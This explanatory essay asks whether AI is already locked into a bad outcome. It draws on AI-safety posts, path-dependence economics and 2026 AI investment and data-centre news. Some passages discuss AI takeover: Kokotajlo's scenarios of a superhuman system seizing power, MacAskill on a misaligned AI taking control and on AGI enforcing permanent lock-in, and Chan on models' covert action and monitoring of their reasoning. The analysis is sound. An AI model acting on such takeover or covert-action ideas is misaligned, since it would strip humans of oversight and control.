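# Is AI already locked into a bad outcome? The arguments, and what evidence would show otherwise

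## What does it mean to say that AI is locked into a bad outcome?

People who say AI is locked into a bad outcome believe that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future, and that nobody can now do much about it. The argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build at great expense. Most people who fear this outcome think it would come from superintelligence, AI that does not yet exist and would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

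People who say AI is locked into a bad outcome are often expressing a general pessimism more than a specific thesis, which makes the claim hard to test. *AI is not inevitable*, a post written against that pessimism, describes people who have watched governments fail on climate change and concluded that countries cannot cooperate, that nobody is in charge, and that the most anyone can do is hope. A few people have stated the claim carefully enough to argue with, but they mean different things by it.

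### Chan's question

Lawrence Chan, who works on AI safety, published three posts in April 2026 under the title *Have we already lost?* He used "we" to mean the AI safety community (the researchers, campaigners and funders who want AI built more cautiously) and "lost" to mean that doom had become "both likely and effectively outside of our control". He answered no, but he felt he could not avoid the question, which he took as a sign of how much more pessimistic he had become since 2024.

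Chan begins with the plan that he and people around him had in 2024. The first step was to gain time, mainly through responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop scaling up its models if tests show dangerous capabilities. The fallback, which nobody liked much, was to win the race by enough months to have some to spare. The next step was to build AI that could do useful research. The alignment techniques could be makeshift, as long as they worked on models able to double or triple researchers' productivity. Finally, people would use this AI labour to find technical and political solutions for superintelligence. Chan concedes that this last step got the least thought, and that many hoped to "wing it". The plan assumed that halting AI was infeasible, that humans didn't have time to solve alignment unaided, and that they could specify the problem well enough to hand it over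 to AI.

A commenter objected that this was one group's plan, and that others in the field had worked to keep different plans viable. If the commenter is right, "the plan is failing" does not by itself imply "we have lost".

The second part of *Have we already lost?* gives Chan's reasons for pessimism. Company safety policies had weakened. Progress had been so fast that he could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which would hurt any plan that needs time. None of the ambitious research programmes that tried to solve large parts of alignment rigorously had achieved a major success. Anthropic, the AI company in which the community had invested most, now employed more than half of the field's talent by his skill-weighted estimate, so a mistake or motivated reasoning there would affect the whole field. The US administration opposed "AI safety" by name and had antagonised the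 allies whose help an international agreement would need. Commenters disagreed most with the point about Anthropic. They said that plenty of organisations work elsewhere, and that the concern was plausible for technical work, because many of the worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, but looked false for policy and public opinion.

Chan also gives several reasons for hope in the third part of *Have we already lost?*. Almost nobody who could build a misaligned superintelligence wants to be killed by one. American voters distrust AI, though more because of electricity use and jobs than extinction. Government AI safety institutes and most company safety teams still exist. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, so plans that depend on a cautious company being in the lead are less far-fetched. Makeshift alignment methods had also kept working at higher levels of capability than some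 people expected. As of April 2026, he judged that models were bad at covert action and that their written reasoning was still useful for monitoring them. Fast progress is bad news, but he thinks it has also made the dangers concrete, and that people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones. His example is Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability.

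Chan's reasons for hope are one well-placed researcher's judgements, written quickly and mostly without numbers. His definition of losing has two parts, "likely" and "outside of our control", and his reasons do not all bear on the same part. Alignment techniques that last longer than expected make doom less likely, whether or not anyone is in control, while public distrust of AI bears on control. Chan does not separate the two, and someone could accept all his reasons for hope about likelihood and still think control is lost.

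### Yudkowsky's pessimism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a better candidate for someone who thinks the outcome is fixed. In a post on April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival was "unattainable", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

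Read literally, that is a claim of certainty, but Yudkowsky's advice does not fit it. He told readers to maximise the log odds of humanity's survival, which would be odd advice if the outcome were already settled. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, took its first claim to be that humanity is "very likely doomed". The reply compared the strategy to that of a good card player who is losing badly, and who works out which unlikely draws would still win the game and plays so as to be ready for them. It objected to the strategy's name, which brings to mind a patient who has stopped fighting. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI, which is also short of certainty.

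By 2025 the claim had become conditional on someone building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, every human being will die. They add that "the situation is not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent its creation.

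The change in between was mostly political. In January 2024 the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) found "a glimmer of hope" in how policymakers and others had begun to discuss extinction risk, and to discuss it better, since the release of ChatGPT. MIRI has not softened its view of alignment itself. It still calls human extinction the default outcome, and it asks for a stop to all AI development until someone solves alignment, a request that makes sense only if stopping is possible.

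So neither Chan nor Yudkowsky, the most quoted pessimist, holds that the outcome is strictly fixed. The 2022 post comes closest to that view, but its practical advice is still to improve the odds.

### The point of no return

Chan feared that the community had passed "the point of no return". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, had defined that phrase in an earlier post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. It is the day on which "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He argued that someone who plans a career around the date an AI system seizes power may find that the chance to help had gone years before.

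Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI system still confined to its own computers. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon have their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The conquest of the world might take years more, but the people who saw it coming can no longer affect it. In the second, without any dramatic event, weak and narrow AI systems are spreading through the economy. Capabilities are improving much faster than alignment techniques, and people are making so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, he adds, the community of safety advocates may have fallen apart.

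The example of the money and the blocked slowdown is closest to what people mean in 2026 when they say it is too late.

Zack Davis, commenting on the post, accepted that the time to prevent something comes before it happens. He objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it is a feature of somebody's plans. For example, the point at which it is too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose the ball has a mass of 1 kg and the only thing available is a net that breaks above a certain momentum. The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so it becomes too late after two seconds if the net can hold 19.6 kg·m/s and after five if it can hold 49, even though the ball falls the same way in both cases.

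Davis also doubted that anyone would find a single date, even after naming the interventions, because influence is lost in too many ways. He argued that a pessimist about alignment should place most of the loss in the past, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything and work on the problem.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this but said that he had not made the mistake. His definition referred to a "we", a group with some influence that might shrink, and he had allowed that it might shrink gradually. He added that he measures the loss from the influence the group has *now*, so the point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". This matters a good deal for Chan's question because, on that reading, the point of no return lies in the future by definition, even if the group has already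 squandered nine tenths of its influence.

That convention is reasonable for planning a career but awkward for asking whether it is already too late. That question needs a fixed measure of how much of the risk a given group could still remove if it took the best action open to it. The action has to be realistic. As another commenter observed, if we define what people "could" do loosely enough, there is never a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the source code of a friendly AI.

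Kokotajlo evidently thinks people can still influence the outcome. In July 2026 his team published Plan A, its best account of what people should do about AI. *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a wish list and a road map. The plan is not a forecast that anyone will follow it.

### Likely and locked

By that measure, how likely a bad outcome is and whether it is locked are separate questions. Suppose the present course carries a 60% risk of a bad outcome. If a group's best effort would cut the risk only to 58%, the outcome is locked for that group. If its best effort would cut the risk to 25%, the outcome is not locked, even though it is just as likely on the present course. The numbers here and in the table are invented for illustration.

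| Risk on the present course | Lowest risk the group could reach | Percentage points removed | Gain in log odds of survival (bits) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 2 | 0.12 | Likely, locked |
| 60% | 25% | 35 | 2.17 | Likely, open |
| 10% | 9% | 1 | 0.17 | Unlikely, locked |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 | 1.00 | Nearly certain, locked |

The log-odds column follows Yudkowsky's way of keeping score. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of those odds is one bit. Cutting the risk from 99.9% to 99.8% therefore gains about eight times as many bits as cutting it from 60% to 58%, although it reduces the risk by only a twentieth as many percentage points. The log scale is useful for choosing between long shots, but it is a poor guide to whether people can still change humanity's fate. Percentage points are a better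 measure of that.

"Locked" means that the group cannot change the outcome much, though there is no sharp line for how large a change must be to count. A locked outcome is still no reason to stop trying, because lowering the risk of extinction by even two percentage points would save about 166 million lives in expectation, given a population of 8.3 billion.

A high estimate of doom, whether 60% or 99.5%, doesn't show that effort is useless, because most such estimates already include a guess about what people will do. A forecaster who puts the risk at 60% because she expects governments to do nothing has not said what would happen if they acted.

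### Locked for whom?

A commenter on the first of Chan's posts objected that being "outside of our control" is a bad definition of losing if other people might still influence the outcome. The AI safety community is small and, apart from its own technical research, works almost entirely by persuading others, who have options it lacks.

A company can delay a model, or use a lead over its rivals to do safety work. It cannot stop its rivals alone, which is the problem in Kokotajlo's example of the confined superhuman system. Governments can pass laws that bind every company in their territory, and together they could do more. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, as Kraus describes it, would require monitoring most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shutting down all research that could lead to superintelligence. No company or campaign group could do either. Voters choose some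 of those governments, and Chan notes that the American public broadly supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that was controversial in the technology industry.

Smaller states may matter too. Chan suggested that American hostility had made European governments readier to take drastic action against a US project if they came to believe in the danger. One commenter asked him what a European leader could do to slow Anthropic down, then offered a partial answer, which was that Taiwan makes its advanced chips with Dutch equipment, so a Dutch refusal to cooperate would slow the growth of everyone's computing power. It is unclear whether a Dutch government would ever do that, but it is an option that safety researchers don't have.

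It follows that an outcome can be locked for each of several groups but open for all of them acting together. If five companies are racing, and any one of them could drop out without changing the risk by more than a percentage point or two, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve almost nothing. A joint decision by all five might still cut the risk by half. A fatalist who says the outcome is locked for the whole world therefore has to show that even joint action couldn't change it.

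Whether an outcome is locked in also depends on whether we consider what a group can do or only what it will do. Suppose a government could cut the risk to 25% but never tries. The outcome was not locked in for the government, but it effectively was for advocates who had tried everything they knew to persuade the government and failed.

### Temporary and permanent lock-in

Philosophers who write about the very long-term future use "lock-in" for something larger. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), asks which events of this century might shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. He uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. In *global value lock-in*, the feature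 is what powerful actors care about. Many different values could have prevailed among them, but after lock-in they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

The mechanism relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. A single dominant power that wanted to preserve its constitution for ever could train an AGI to understand that constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It could put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. It could periodically reload the original copy to check that later versions had not drifted. The ordinary causes of political change, such as death, forgetting and heirs with different ideas, would no longer operate. MacAskill adds that people might stop ageing or design the next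 generation to share their views.

Money, rivalry and politics, rather than anything of that kind, keep today's companies and governments on their current course. A market crash or an election can weaken all three. "Path dependence" means that early events shape which later options are easy, difficult or no longer available. It is often a more accurate term than "lock-in" for what has happened so far. MacAskill prefers it even for permanent lock-in, because he sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and a large amount of predictable path dependence.

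An outcome can also be locked in under one sense but not the other. If the best possible effort would reduce a risk only from 60% to 58%, nobody can steer the outcome, but it isn't locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, because either result could still happen. Conversely, one of MacAskill's central cases of lock-in is a regime whose rulers could reform it at any time but never will.

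Temporary lock-in matters because it could lead to permanent lock-in. If a misaligned AI system takes over, MacAskill expects that it would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, and humans would have no way to regain control. For that to happen, today's course would only have to stay hard to change until someone built the system, not for centuries.

### Three premises

The claim that AI is locked into a bad outcome is really three claims:

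1. No group, and no realistic combination of groups, can change the present course of AI development much.
2. That course leaves no safer path open within it. Even with the same companies going at the same speed, no change in technique or oversight would lower the risk substantially.
3. Staying on the course ends badly.

The fatalist's case fails unless all three claims are true. If the first is false, people can slow down or stop. If the first is true but the second is false, the race continues but developers may still get through it, which is roughly what Chan hopes for when he points to makeshift alignment and a competitive Anthropic. If the third is false, humanity is stuck on a course that turns out tolerably well.

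People who sound equally gloomy often disagree about which premises are true. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the second and third but deny the first, which is why they wrote a book for the general public. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* agrees with them but would put "probably" before "dies", which slightly weakens the third premise. The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, do not feel able to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but they are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone can delay it everywhere until alignment is guaranteed. They lean towards the first premise and suspend judgement on the third. Kraus thinks the third is unproven and also doubts the second, since developers might use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

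If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the premises were independent, the whole claim would have about a 51% chance. But they are not independent, and one of the links between them weakens the fatalist's case. As AI becomes more visibly dangerous, the third premise becomes more plausible but the first becomes less so, because frightened people and governments may act. Chan argues along these lines that fast progress has made the danger concrete. Kraus makes the same point about the book, whose fictional takeover happens in a world that has barely reacted to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks", a generalisation that Kraus thinks would need a book of its own to assess.

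## Has investment made AI too costly to slow?

In one of Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return, people are making so much money from AI that political opposition blocks any slowdown. If that has already happened, the fatalist's first premise is true and nobody can change the present course much. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how technologies become hard to abandon. They mostly studied typewriters and railways, but the mechanisms they described are general enough to look for in AI.

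### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the basic model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published its best-known version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is more valuable to them at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

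The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version of the model in *Path Dependence*. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a buyer who prefers A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. Every earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first all buyers follow their own tastes, and each is equally likely to prefer A or B, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once A leads by more than 20, its extra adoptions add more than the 2 points that buyers who prefer B lose by switching, so everyone buys A from then on. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, calls this threshold "a point of no return". With Puffert's numbers, one technology reaches it after a little over 400 purchases on average, and A and B are equally likely to win.

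Arthur concluded that nobody could predict the winner from supply and demand alone, that the winner might be the worse technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily dislodge it. The subsidy needed is always finite, but it grows with the lead, so one that is large enough early can be too small later. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 per buyer is enough to bring B's natural customers back. When A leads by 100, bringing them back takes a subsidy of 8, and winning over everybody takes 12. Arthur wrote in 1983 that small subsidies do nothing for the excluded technology, but large ones can swing the market and drive out the dominant one.

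### QWERTY and its critics

Paul David, another economist, made the idea famous with the QWERTY keyboard. According to Puffert, the layout was designed partly to stop the keys jamming on an early typewriter that soon went out of use. QWERTY survived because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire trained typists, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. David argued that the same loop later shut out the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which experiments had found to be better.

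Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that those experiments were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most, too little to pay for retraining typists. Puffert points out that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won, but they seriously weakened the standard example of lock-in to an inferior technology.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis extended the criticism to the theory of path dependence, and distinguished three degrees of it. In the first, history decides the outcome but nothing is lost, as when a country drives on the left. In the second, the outcome is worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known in time, or changing would cost more than it gained. In the third, a better outcome is available and worth the cost, but people still don't get it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought only the third degree contradicted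 standard economics, and they doubted that it ever happened, because somebody would make money by fixing the problem.

A second version of Arthur's model illustrates their point. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 0.3, so B is the better technology once more than 30 people use it. Buyers who look only at today's payoff all choose A. A company that owned B could sell it at a loss to the first buyers and raise the price later. It would need to give discounts totalling about 63 points over the first twenty sales, after which B would match A. If it waited until A had 90 users, the discounts would total more than 380. Puffert replies that in the real cases nobody knew the later payoffs, so nobody knew which technology to subsidise.

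Fatalists about AI are describing second-degree path dependence, in which a safer path would have been better but switching to it now costs more than anyone can pay. People who campaign for slower development believe the path dependence is third-degree, meaning that a switch is still affordable. The profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on gives these campaigners little help, because a company that lowered the risk of human extinction could not charge everyone who benefited, so some other force would have to drive the change. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) reached a similar conclusion with their own model, in which a technology breaks out of lock-in only when a third selection mechanism, besides the market and the technology itself, upsets it.

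### The urn

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied these ideas to politics. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), he defines a path-dependent process as one in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely, because the cost of switching to a once plausible alternative keeps rising.

He illustrates it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at any value, and the early draws largely determine which.

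Suppose that 8 of the first 10 draws are red, so that the urn holds 9 red balls and 3 black. With *r* red and *b* black balls in the urn, the probability that red is in the majority in the long run equals the chance of getting fewer than *r* heads in *r* + *b* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. In this case, that is the chance of fewer than 9 heads in 11 tosses, which is 97%. The table shows what happens if somebody who wants a black majority adds black balls by hand, either at this stage or after 100 draws.

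| Contents of the urn | Red | Black | Chance of a long-run red majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8 reds in 10 draws | 9 | 3 | 97% |
| The same urn with 8 black balls added | 9 | 11 | 32% |
| After 80 reds in 100 draws | 81 | 21 | over 99.9999% |
| The same urn with 8 black balls added | 81 | 29 | over 99.9999% |
| The same urn with 66 black balls added | 81 | 87 | 32% |

Adding eight balls to the urn after ten draws is enough to reverse the odds. After a hundred draws, eight balls make almost no difference, and reversing the odds takes 66. In both cases the number added is about two thirds of the number already in the urn, so acting late is a problem for anyone whose resources have not grown as fast as the urn. That usually includes campaign groups, but it may not include a government that can tax or license the whole industry.

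Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this kind of process because people mostly have to act together, formal institutions resist change, those who hold power can use it to gain more, and it's often unclear what has worked. He also mentions a looser meaning of path dependence, in which earlier events matter because they provoke a reaction in another direction. He sets that meaning aside for clarity, but it fits what has happened to American data centres rather well.

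### Carbon lock-in

Unruh (2000) argues in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels, even when cleaner and sometimes cheaper technologies were available, because technologies and institutions grow up together and support each other. He calls the combination a techno-institutional complex. For example, governments build roads, which attract drivers, whose fuel taxes pay for more roads. Supply industries, engineering departments, unions and motoring clubs grow up around the roads, all with reasons to lobby for more.

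Finance strengthens the loop. Unruh reports that American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own cash flow between 1952 and 1995, and profitable companies mostly reinvested that money in what they already did well. Banks prefer to lend to firms with collateral and a record of repaying, which tend to be the established ones. Governments can reinforce this by guaranteeing returns or treating the technology as a matter of national security. They usually support the system rather than any one company. For example, the US government sued General Motors for breaking competition law while it continued to extend the road network.

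Unruh argues that carbon lock-in is persistent but not permanent, and that it can only delay a change of technology. Whale oil gave way to gas and then to electric light, and canals gave way to railways and then to lorries.

### How much money is in AI

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested $1.1 trillion since the AI boom began in 2023 and plan to spend $745 billion in 2026, according to CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), a Russian article that draws on the *Financial Times*. The article also cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, who expects US spending on AI infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year.

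Revenue has grown even faster, from a much lower base. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to the end of September 2026, 1,200% more than a year earlier, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report. About half of that came in the last three months, since WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. This is where increasing returns come in, because customers' payments fund computing power for better models, which attract more customers. If Anthropic had sold nothing for the first nine months of 2025, it would have lost about $2.6 billion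 in revenue, compared with $33 billion for the same months of 2026.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's October figure together work out to about $118 billion a year, still only about a sixth of what the four largest investors plan to spend in 2026. Those four have other customers and businesses, but CNews reports that the return on much of their spending depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money to pay for computing. Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. When Anthropic went public, a group of companies including the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, along with Google and Microsoft, invested another $26 billion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprinted CBS News report. Several of these investors sell AI developers the chips and computing they run on,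 so they have a reason to want those customers to keep growing.

This differs from Unruh's account, in which incumbents funded themselves from profits. Much of the AI industry needs new outside money every year, and outside investors can lose confidence, as they began to in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, describes a week in which the debt of several AI infrastructure companies fell sharply and the cloud provider CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of its stock market value. SoftBank's SB Energy and Firmus, a data-centre company that Nvidia backs, delayed or shelved their listings, and OpenAI put off its own. Expectations can drive a retreat as well as a boom, but Pierson's urn cannot represent a retreat because no ball is ever taken out of it.

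### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, about 956 million of them sold by the company and the rest by existing shareholders. Including the private placements, the company raised about $105 billion before fees. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. That valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting all the shares it may yet have to issue, as The Paypers reports.

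Selling shares to the public ties more people's savings to a company's growth. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for ordinary investors. Its seven founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and the listing will make thousands of employees millionaires, at least on paper. If announcing a pause cut the share price by 20%, the founders' stake alone would lose about $30 billion in value.

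But the listing also gives the company some new freedom. Shareholders can't ask for their money back, as lenders can, and with $105 billion of new money the company can go longer without having to please the next investor. The prospectus warns buyers that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee it, so they can't easily claim later that they weren't warned. It's too early to tell which effect will be stronger.

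AI and the stock market now depend on each other. The Nasdaq rose 1.9% in early trading on the day of Anthropic's debut, but by then it had fallen more than 11% since early October amid worries about an AI bubble. Nobody had slowed AI on purpose, and the economy absorbed the fall. This weakens the argument that slowing AI would do too much damage because share prices would drop. However, the economy might not absorb a much deeper fall, and a government that caused one would be blamed.

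### OpenAI's board

OpenAI is the clearest case of investors limiting what a board could do, even though its structure was meant to prevent that. A non-profit controlled the company, and its investors had no vote. Those investors included Microsoft, which had backed it with about $13 billion, according to Bank Automation News' *Microsoft abandons data center projects, TD Cowen says*. On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

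Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

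Money was only part of the explanation. The board said very little about its reasons, which made it hard for anyone to take its side, and many employees were loyal to Altman. The directors still had the legal power to hold out, but the pressure from investors and employees meant they would have been left controlling a company with hardly any staff, and they were not willing to accept that.

OpenAI's later investors wrote demands for a restructuring into their contracts. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if the change was not complete by the end of that year. OpenAI first proposed that its non-profit give up control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the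 attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns and gave Microsoft about 27% of the company. The non-profit received about 26% and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The investors got most of what they wanted financially, but the non-profit kept control, largely because the law supported two state officials who had no money in the company. However, this is the same kind of power that had not worked for the non-profit's board in 2023, and nobody has yet tested whether the non-profit could use it against shareholders who now have far more to lose.

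### What sunk costs do and don't do

Money a company has already spent is no reason to carry on, because it is gone whatever the company does next. A sensible decision compares only future revenue with future costs. The four big companies have spent $1.1 trillion on data centres and might be embarrassed to stop, but that spending is not in itself a reason to spend the next $745 billion.

Past spending does change how much an owner would lose by stopping. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and equip, lasts five years, brings in $3 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. Before construction, the project would only break even, so cancelling it costs the owner nothing. On the day it opens, closing it for good would cost the owner $10 billion in future income after running costs, minus the resale value of the equipment. After four years, the lost income would be only $2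 billion. The cost of stopping jumps when the owner builds, then falls as the equipment wears out, unless the owner keeps buying more.

Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment does. For AI that isn't long, since cloud companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years, and developers want the newest chips well before then. In the urn model, this means old balls keep disappearing, so the urn never gets so full that new ones stop mattering.

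Some of what the money buys lasts longer. Most of the world's railways still use George Stephenson's gauge, long after the original rails and wagons went out of service, because operators replaced track and wagons at different times and each had to fit the other. The equivalents in AI are trained engineers, software written for particular chips, and businesses that have reorganised their work around a model. These tie customers to AI in general, or to one supplier, but do not oblige anyone to train a more powerful model next year.

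That distinction matters because most proposals to slow AI concern new frontier models. The chips that train a new model can also run existing ones for paying customers, so a company that paused training would not have to switch its data centres off. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, wrote in Mint in November 2026 that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the capabilities they can use are still modest. If he's right, developers could earn a good deal more from the models they already have. He also thinks heavy spending on training pushes developers to find revenue quickly. A developer that stopped training would still lose customers to any rival that carried on, but competition would cause much the same loss even if the data centres had been free.

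### Projects that stopped

Companies have often dropped data-centre projects, though not always in a way that slowed AI. By March 2025 Microsoft had abandoned plans for about 2 gigawatts of capacity in the US and Europe, which analysts at TD Cowen attributed to oversupply. Google and Meta took over some of the space in Europe. ITPro's *First Microsoft, now AWS* reported that a few weeks later Amazon paused talks on some leases abroad but said its expansion plans had not fundamentally changed. These cases show that one company can pull back at little cost when another wants the capacity it gives up, but that doesn't slow the industry as a whole.

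Shortages have had more effect on the total. US data-centre capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later, the first drop since 2020, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*. Developers were waiting for permits, zoning decisions and electricity. In April 2026 TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* reported a Bloomberg estimate that between a third and a half of US data centres planned for the year would open late or never, mainly because parts and power were scarce. Demand for AI did not weaken, and only 1.4% of data-centre space in the main markets stood empty at the end of 2025, a record low.

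Local opposition then began to stop data centre projects. By the end of September 2026, developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects that year after sustained local opposition, half of it in the third quarter, according to Heatmap Pro data in Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were cancelled. New York has imposed a moratorium, and so has Texas, where the industry had been moving because land was easier to find. In August, 75% of Americans told pollsters they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier they had been about evenly divided. More than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

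The cancelled $260 billion is the full cost of projects that would have taken years to build, so it looks larger than it should beside the $800 billion or more that Heatmap expects the biggest technology companies to spend this year alone. Many of the cancelled projects might never have been built anyway, since analysts at Bernstein regard only about 35% of the planned US pipeline as credible. A developer turned away by one county can also try another county or country. However, Heatmap thinks its total for cancelled projects is too low, because about 40% of projects never disclose their costs.

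The opponents mostly object to noise, electricity use and environmental damage, so their success is weak evidence of how many people fear superintelligence. But as the industry builds more, it gains more neighbours who could object. Their opposition is the reaction against the path that Pierson mentioned and set aside, and it may be the third selection mechanism that Dolfsma and Leydesdorff were looking for.

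Rajan argues that the slowdown could reach frontier development too. With less computing power in the medium term, investors would have to limit how much of it goes into developing models and keep more for paying customers. That would give chip supply and regulation time to catch up. He may be right, but a developer could instead raise prices for customers and protect its training budget, especially if it believed the next model would decide who leads the industry. Developers' accounts would settle this if they showed how computing power was divided between training and customers.

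### The price of slowing

Each of these mechanisms makes slowing AI harder, though not impossible, and how much harder depends on who is trying to slow it. A single company that slowed now would lose tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and its share price, on which its employees' wealth depends, would fall. It might also lose the employees, a risk OpenAI's board faced. A chief executive who wanted to stop training frontier models would need shareholders and employees willing to accept these losses, or enough votes to overrule them.

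For a government, the cost of a slowdown is lost demand across the economy. If spending on AI infrastructure really runs at 3.6% of GDP, halving it in one year would cut demand by about 1.8% of GDP, roughly the size of a mild recession. The loss to the US economy would be smaller because much of the equipment is imported. A rule that slowed only the training of new frontier models, and left companies free to sell access to existing ones, would cost far less. Governments have accepted bigger losses than that for reasons they thought good enough. They can also act before a data centre exists, when stopping costs least, as Texas and New York have in effect done.

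Political lock-in could still prevent a slowdown. An industry with this much money can gain influence through election spending and lobbying, and Unruh's example of the highway lobby shows how long such influence can last. In November 2026, however, investors were worried about voters' "stinging rebuke of AI" in the midterm elections and a possible crackdown by Democrats, which would be surprising if the industry's spending had already settled the political outcome.

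Unruh argues that lock-in only delays change, which is less reassuring for AI than for energy. An economy that gives up coal thirty years late does great damage before it stops, but a slowdown in AI might come too late if somebody had already built a superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026, it was becoming easier to slow the building of new data centres, as lenders and neighbours turned against them, but harder for Anthropic to slow down, because it had just acquired public shareholders.

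## Does competition force every developer to race?

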